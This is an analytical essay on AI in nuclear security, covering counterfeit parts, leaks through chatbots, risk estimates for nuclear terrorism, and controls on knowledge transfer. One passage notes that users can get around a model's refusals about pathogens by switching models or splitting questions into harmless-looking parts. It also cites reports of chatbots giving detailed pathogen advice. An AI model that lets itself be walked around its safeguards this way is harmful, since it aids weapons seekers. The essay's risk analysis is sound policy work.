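Staff could also leak secrets by entering them into AI tools. In 2023 Samsung employees put source code and internal meeting documents into ChatGPT, and the company then banned such tools. Nuclear staff might do the same with the route and timing of a shipment. They might also reveal which obsolete parts a plant is struggling to find, and a counterfeiter would then know what to offer. In a joint report in 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States called such leaks a significant risk.

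Hobbs and Naser overstate the exposure from such leaks when they write that chatbot data sits on servers that "become publicly accessible as training data". Whether a provider trains on a customer's data depends on the contract and the settings, and training on a document does not publish it. But the plant still loses control over who can see the information, which is a good reason to keep sensitive material off outside services it has not approved.

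Many AI models are also opaque, and even their developers cannot fully explain how the models reach a particular answer. Nuclear regulators expect operators to justify their safety and security decisions with clear arguments and evidence, so a low score from a model would not be enough to justify a decision about a supplier. Hobbs and Naser think operators can still use AI, but want them to decide how much human involvement each use needs. They expect decisions about suppliers will always need some.

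As in open-source intelligence, an AI tool's opacity matters less when staff can easily check its answer. If the tool flags that two apparently independent suppliers share an address, a buyer can look up both addresses, but a risk score with no explanation gives the buyer nothing to check.

Even a good model can do harm if people rely on it too much. Most users of supply chain tools have no training in AI and may not notice when an output is wrong. People have long detected counterfeits by looking closely at them, and Hobbs and Naser worry that inspectors who leave this to software may become worse at it. They offer no measurements of such a decline among parts inspectors, but the concern is reasonable because a plant would need those skills most when the software had failed.

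Finally, the AI system may contain counterfeit software. Developers build models with ready-made code, often from public collections. In 2023 the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, put malicious packages into such collections and used them to steal cryptocurrency. In March 2024, attackers spread a fake version of a tool for Python, the programming language most AI developers use. Hobbs and Naser wrote in 2025 that no attack of this kind seemed to have targeted an AI system yet.

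The statistics they add are weaker than these examples. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, found that 37 percent of the world's software was unlicensed. But an unlicensed copy may be identical to the genuine program, so this figure doesn't measure how much software is malicious. The security company Venafi found that 75 percent of security professionals considered the software supply chain their biggest blind spot, but this is weak evidence because it comes from an opinion survey by a company that sells protection.

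### Fake companies and false certificates

Sellers of counterfeit parts can also use AI. They have to look like real businesses, and generative AI can produce faces and career histories for employees who do not exist. In 2022 the news site Insider found several companies whose websites showed AI-generated pictures of invented staff. One of the companies had a contract with the police department in Austin, Texas.

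Hobbs and Naser then discuss AOG Technics, a company that sold fraudulent aircraft parts, which ended up with major airlines. After the company was exposed in 2023, Bloomberg reported that the LinkedIn profiles of several of its executives, including the head of quality assurance, were fake. Hobbs and Naser acknowledge that AI does not appear to have played a part.

The same is true of their nuclear examples, which are the Korean certificates, false manufacturing records at the Creusot Forge in France and false data on fuel pellets at Sellafield in England. They state that none of these involved AI. The publisher's announcement, VCDNP's *Expert Papers* (2025), wrongly describes the paper's cases of counterfeit items and false certificates as "all enhanced with the help of AI".

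The cases do prove that false documents can go undetected at nuclear sites for years. As evidence that AI could produce such documents, Hobbs and Naser cite FORGE, a system that fills an organisation's servers with realistic fake files so that a thief cannot tell which one is real. This evidence already looks dated, because general-purpose language models can now write a convincing technical document on request. Case Lackner and Zarka list better counterfeit certificates among the ways criminals could use these models.

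In the nuclear cases, people inside the business falsified the records. They already had the right forms, the technical vocabulary and their customers' trust, so AI would have saved them a little time. It would help an outsider far more, because someone who knows nothing about the industry would otherwise make obvious mistakes.

Buyers will therefore catch fewer forgeries by spotting clumsy wording or an odd layout, and will need to confirm certificates with whoever issued them. A buyer can detect even a perfect forgery by phoning the laboratory, using a number from an independent source, and asking whether it tested the part. This check would not have been enough in the Korean cable case, where the operator's own managers allegedly knew about the failed tests.

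### Could AI catch the counterfeits?

Few companies know who supplies their suppliers. In a 2021 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, only 2 percent of companies could map their supply chains beyond the second tier. AI tools can fill in some of the gaps by combining customs declarations, shipping records and descriptions of orders. Hobbs and Naser mention two American companies that sell such services, Altana and Exiger, and Exiger already has customers in the US nuclear sector.

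Other tools examine the parts themselves. Cybord, an Israeli company, compares images and other measurements of electronic components with large collections of data on genuine and counterfeit ones. Its software checks the manufacturer's markings and looks for cracks and corrosion.

Hobbs and Naser describe these products mainly from company websites and news coverage, and do not report how many counterfeits the products catch or how many genuine parts they reject. The most striking number in this part of the paper, Amazon's claim that AI cut the time needed to identify and store its stock by 75 percent, does not concern counterfeits.

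The tools might have helped in some of the handbook's cases. A good map of the supply chain could have revealed the unauthorised distributor behind the Canadian amplifiers. Software that compared the new bearings at Laguna Verde with the old ones might have detected the different design. Neither tool would have helped much with the Korean cables, because the supplier was a real company with a real contract and its cables would have looked normal. The test report was falsified. Catching that kind of fraud takes an independent test or a comparison of the report with the laboratory's original data, and software could help with the comparison.

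False alarms should be easier to manage at a nuclear plant than at a port. Suppose a plant receives 10,000 components, five of them counterfeit, and the software flags all five along with 1 percent of the genuine ones. Staff would have about 105 components to examine, and could set them aside for laboratory tests without holding up a queue of lorries. The danger is that the software will miss counterfeits, particularly if staff rely on its approval and skip their usual checks.

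Hobbs and Naser also suggest that cameras that detect missing safety equipment, such as helmets, could be trained to spot workers behaving suspiciously around parts. This is much more speculative. Someone who swaps a component may look just like someone doing maintenance, and constant monitoring could make employees less willing to report problems, when a good security culture depends on such reports.

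### Keeping people involved

The paper's main remedy is to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person takes part in a system's decisions and can change them. Hobbs and Naser prefer this to a person "on the loop", who only supervises. They recommend introducing AI gradually, with people actively reviewing the choice of suppliers, purchases of critical parts, and test and certification data.

Hobbs and Naser also explain how human oversight can go wrong. The plant loses much of the benefit of AI if the system can do nothing without a person's approval, and an overseer who trusts the system too much becomes complacent and less able to notice problems. They call for a careful balance but do not say how an operator would know it had found one.

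Complacency seems to be only part of the difficulty, because in the worst counterfeiting cases people were already reviewing the documents. At the Creusot Forge, which makes heavy components for reactors, checks eventually found irregularities in the records of roughly 400 parts going back to 1965. The French nuclear regulator had allegedly been raising concerns since 2005. In September 2016, while the forge was already under investigation, employees allegedly falsified another certificate. On-site inspectors from Areva, which ran the forge, and from its customer EDF reportedly missed it, and it came to light only when a team from five other countries visited later that year.

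The visiting team had no stake in the forge's output, and a plant could apply the same principle to AI by giving its reviewers evidence that comes from neither the software nor the supplier. Reviewers could get test results directly from the laboratory. They could also send a random sample of approved parts for testing, because staff who examine only the parts the software flags won't find the faults it misses. Hobbs and colleagues recommend inspecting parts at the factory, on delivery, before installation and periodically afterwards, which gives a plant several chances to make such checks. Managers could measure complacency by slipping a few known counterfeits into deliveries and counting how many the reviewers catch.

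## What does his work say about AI and the spread of CBRN weapons?

As of December 2026, Hobbs does not appear to have published any assessment of whether AI models help people acquire CBRN weapons, and the publications on his profile include none. King's College London does list proliferation and CBRN terrorism among his research areas, and he has taught master's courses on nuclear and biological weapons. His 2025 paper with Naser mentions "nefarious actors", but these are counterfeiters, who might use AI to produce false supplier documents.

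Other people at King's have written about AI and nuclear weapons, and their work is easily mistaken for Hobbs's. Favaro and Williams (2021) wrote the evidence that CSSS sent in May 2021 to a parliamentary inquiry on technology and foreign policy. It concerns crises between states that already have nuclear weapons. Favaro and Williams surveyed 61 experts and concluded that the most worrying technologies were those that distort information, such as deepfakes and satellite jamming.

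Two of Hobbs's works bear on the question. One is an article about estimating the chance of nuclear terrorism, and the other is a handbook on how universities protect nuclear material and sensitive knowledge. The applications to AI suggested here are inferences that Hobbs has not made in print.

### Why estimates of nuclear terrorism differ so much

*Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) compares two published estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack, which differ by a factor of more than a billion. Both come from political scientists. Graham Allison of Harvard put the chance at more than one in two, and John Mueller of Ohio State University put it at one in three billion.

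Part of the gap exists because the two estimates measure different things. Allison's 2004 book gave those odds for the coming decade, or about 7 percent a year. Mueller's figure is the chance that a single attempt gets past twenty obstacles, with odds of one in three at each. If terrorists made one attempt a year, the estimates would still differ by a factor of more than a hundred million.

Downes and Hobbs explain the disagreement through probability theory. One way to find a probability is to count past cases. Insurers know from accident records that young men crash more often than other drivers, and anyone who analyses the same records in the same way should get the same answer. This method needs many comparable cases, but no terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear bomb.

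The alternative is to treat a probability as a degree of belief, which Downes and Hobbs call the subjective Bayesian approach. An analyst's beliefs must be consistent, so that the chances of all possible outcomes add up to 100 percent, but two consistent analysts can still disagree completely. Known frequencies of similar events usually keep their estimates close. A doctor judging whether a patient's lump is cancerous can draw on thousands of earlier patients, but analysts of nuclear terrorism have only a handful of known thefts and some ambiguous statements by terrorist groups.

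Downes and Hobbs call the distance between the available data and the event the "knowledge gap". More training in statistics cannot close it, because the missing information is about the world. When the gap is very large, they call the risk a "virtual risk", one that cannot be given a meaningful number. They take the term from the geographer John Adams, who distinguished virtual risks from risks that people sense directly and risks, like cholera, that science reveals. Their example is an invasion by hostile aliens. In *Nuclear terrorism*, a shorter version for general readers, they conclude that the figures Allison and Mueller give illustrate those two writers' opinions, "nothing more, nothing less".

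They illustrate the problem with a model by Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard. Bunn assumed a yearly chance of around 30 percent that a terrorist group would try to buy nuclear material on the black market, and a 20 percent chance that it would succeed. His evidence came from two groups, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had both tried and failed. That record fits a success rate of 2 percent at least as well as one of 20 percent.

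### What happens when analysts multiply guesses

Bunn used an event tree, a method that engineers apply to reactor accidents. The analyst divides an attack into steps, estimates the chance of success at each one given success at those before it, and multiplies. Downes and Hobbs describe a chain in which an insider defeats a site's security, the material gets past the detectors, and the group builds a device, moves it to the target and detonates it:

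$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

If one analyst gives the group a 0.1 chance of success at every step and another gives it 0.5, their overall estimates are one in 100,000 and about one in 32. A fivefold difference on each step is unremarkable where evidence is so thin, but it makes the totals differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The gap widens as steps are added. If Mueller had chosen even odds at his twenty obstacles instead of one in three, his answer would have been about one in a million.

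If an AI model doubled the group's chance of building the device, the first total would rise to 0.00002 and the second to about 0.06. Both analysts would agree that the risk had doubled, but they still wouldn't know whose total was right. The same problem affects research on "uplift", the extra help a person gets from an AI model compared with other sources. Even if an experiment showed that a model doubles novices' success at one task, the overall chance of an attack could still be tiny or alarming.

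In this example, AI's effect also depends on which steps it helps with. If AI doubled the chance of success at all five steps, the first total would be 32 times as high. But a chatbot can't supply enriched uranium, so its help with nuclear weapons would probably vary widely from step to step.

### Attackers who change their plans

Downes and Hobbs's second objection is that terrorists, unlike faulty reactor pumps, change their behaviour in response to defences. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorist groups took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, and these killed about as many people. Someone smuggling uranium may likewise avoid a border crossing once new detectors there are announced. Bunn acknowledged that attackers adapt but did not include this in his model.

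To estimate the chance that a group will try the black market, an analyst using an event tree also has to know the group's overall strategy, which is what the analyst is using the model to find out. In 2008 the US National Research Council made the same criticism of the government's bioterrorism assessments, saying that the probabilities of attackers' choices should be outputs of the analysis, not inputs. A fixed sequence of steps also treats all groups alike, although Aum Shinrikyo operated in a rich country with working security services and al-Qaeda often operated in states without them.

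The same objection would apply to estimates of AI safeguards. If a developer trains its model to refuse questions about pathogens, a determined user can try another model, split the question into harmless-looking parts, or go back to textbooks. An estimate that assumes the user gives up will exaggerate the benefit of the refusal. Adaptation could also lead attackers away from CBRN weapons, because AI might make simpler attacks easier.

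### The case for using numbers anyway

Bunn used a model to estimate a 29 percent chance of nuclear terrorism over a decade. He argued that a model is useful because it makes its assumptions explicit and lets officials compare policies, and he invited readers who disagreed with his numbers to substitute their own. In his model, the best way to intervene was to secure weapons-usable material. That conclusion can hold even if the 29 percent estimate is quite uncertain.

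Downes and Hobbs accept much of this, and praise the model for breaking an intractable question into smaller ones. They think models help analysts organise their thinking and find where experts disagree. Specialists could go through a chain together, and researchers could then investigate the steps where their estimates differed most. They also suggest replacing fixed chains with models in which each policy changes the odds of moving from one stage to the next. Some stages might need separate methods, such as studies of ordinary black markets to understand the sale of nuclear material. They warn that any model can hide important features of a problem by limiting how analysts look at it.

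Downes and Hobbs's advice that decision-makers avoid numerical estimates of likelihood is harder to follow. Suppose a nuclear attack would cost a trillion dollars, and a security programme would halve the chance of one. The programme is worth $5 million if the total probability is one in 100,000, and nearly $16 billion if it is one in 32. A finance ministry has to decide how much to spend, and its decision implies some view of the probability even if nobody writes it down. A range, with the reasons for its width, would help the ministry more than no estimate. Downes and Hobbs also give no test for when a knowledge gap is too large for numbers, so "virtual" risk looks more like one end of a scale than a separate kind.

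Different parts of the problem of AI and CBRN weapons would fall at different points on that scale. Researchers can measure some of the steps, for instance by giving novices a harmless laboratory task with and without an AI model. They can also study past chemical terrorism, such as Aum Shinrikyo's release of sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995. It is much harder to measure how many people want such weapons and what they would do if one route closed. The 2017 argument is therefore strongest against a single figure for the chance of an AI-assisted attack and weakest against a measured effect on one task.

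### Controlling what people know

If AI does help people seeking weapons, much of the help will be knowledge. Governments already try to control such knowledge through strategic trade controls, which are licensing and other rules on exporting goods, software and technology with weapons uses. These rules cover blueprints and manuals, and intangible technology transfer (ITT), which means passing on controlled know-how by email, teaching, conversation or electronic file. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, which makes it hard to control. For example, the methods for making good carbon fibre parts are used for sports equipment, but also for missiles and machinery that produces weapons-grade material.

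Scott, Peel and colleagues (2020), in *Catalogue of Case Studies on Intangible Technology Transfers*, describe how this affected two British universities. In 2014 the US Department of Commerce put a Beijing aeronautical institute on a watch list for its role in supplying Iran's ballistic missile programme through a Chinese middleman. The following year the *Financial Times* reported that Imperial College London and the University of Birmingham had research agreements with the institute and its parent company, the state aerospace group AVIC. Imperial's projects examined how aircraft materials behave when shaped, joined or struck. One used a high-velocity gun for impact tests, a type of equipment also relevant to developing nuclear weapons.

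Imperial said it had checked AVIC before signing and had consulted the government's export control office. It also described the work as fundamental research, which the rules exempt. Birmingham said its involvement had ended before the institute went on the list. Scott and colleagues judge that the risk of a leak to Iran is small, and say there is not enough public information to tell whether either university broke the law. They advise universities to screen foreign partners against sanctions lists before signing and regularly afterwards, to consider what else their laboratory equipment could be used for, and to vet visiting researchers.

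Ian Stewart, Dominic Williams and Nick Gillard wrote the 2016 King's report on ITT that preceded this catalogue. Hobbs was not an author of either. He did co-write, with seven others, a 2022 handbook on nuclear security in universities and research institutes. The handbook covers the protection of nuclear and radiological materials and of related "sensitive information, knowledge and technologies", according to King's College London's *New report analyses nuclear security in academic and research settings* (2022).

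The authors interviewed academics and professional staff at six institutions: Georgia Tech and Purdue in the United States, South Africa's nuclear energy corporation, a South Korean non-proliferation institute, Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences, and King's. They looked for good practices that other institutions could copy. They came from King's and the South Korean institute, so two of the six cases were their own employers. That probably gave them better access but may also have made criticism harder.

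Trade controls work best when officials know who is sending what to whom. In Imperial's case, officials could examine a named partner, an agreement and a list of projects. A public chatbot answers strangers, often in small pieces, and draws heavily on published material. A system designed for exports and research partnerships would probably miss most of these exchanges. Controls might apply more directly when a researcher pastes a restricted design into an AI service hosted abroad, since the upload could count as a transfer, depending on the law and who can read the file.

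Controlling who can use a model is easier than controlling each answer it gives. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* that Anthropic restricted public access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most advanced model, in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities. This restriction resembles an export licence, except that a company rather than a government decides who gets one. It cannot work for a model whose developer has already published the weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

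### What other specialists have found

Specialists who do address AI and CBRN weapons have reached more direct conclusions. Herzog and colleagues cite a 2026 safety report which found that several leading AI developers had recently restricted their systems because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. This does not prove that the models help, but it is a reasonable ground for precautions when the possible harm is so great.

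Tests of chatbots provide more specific evidence. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) discusses a *New York Times* report in which biosecurity experts questioned publicly available chatbots and received strikingly detailed suggestions about acquiring, assembling and using dangerous pathogens. Alexe is concerned that such tools lower long-standing barriers to biological and toxin attacks. Tests of this kind show what information an expert who knows what to ask can get from a chatbot, but not whether a beginner could carry out the instructions. In the five-step example, they cover the knowledge needed for some steps but don't measure the chance of completing any of them.

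*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2026) examines how AI could affect the proliferation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next ten years. Its starting point is that these weapons have relied heavily on human expertise. If AI can replace some of that expertise, the export controls and vetting that now focus on skilled people will address less of the proliferation risk.

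Case Lackner and Kara (2025) come closest to Hobbs's own field in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, which deals with the risk that criminals and other attackers will misuse advanced AI against nuclear materials and facilities. They conclude that AI developers and the nuclear security community will have to share responsibility, but that the burden will fall disproportionately on the nuclear security community. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up, helped run the consultations behind the report, and its members have an interest in that conclusion. The conclusion is still plausible, because nuclear operators control the material and the buildings, and cannot make every developer in the world restrict its models. Case Lackner and Kara recommend permanent channels of communication between the two groups, and security measures that can be adapted as AI models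 change.
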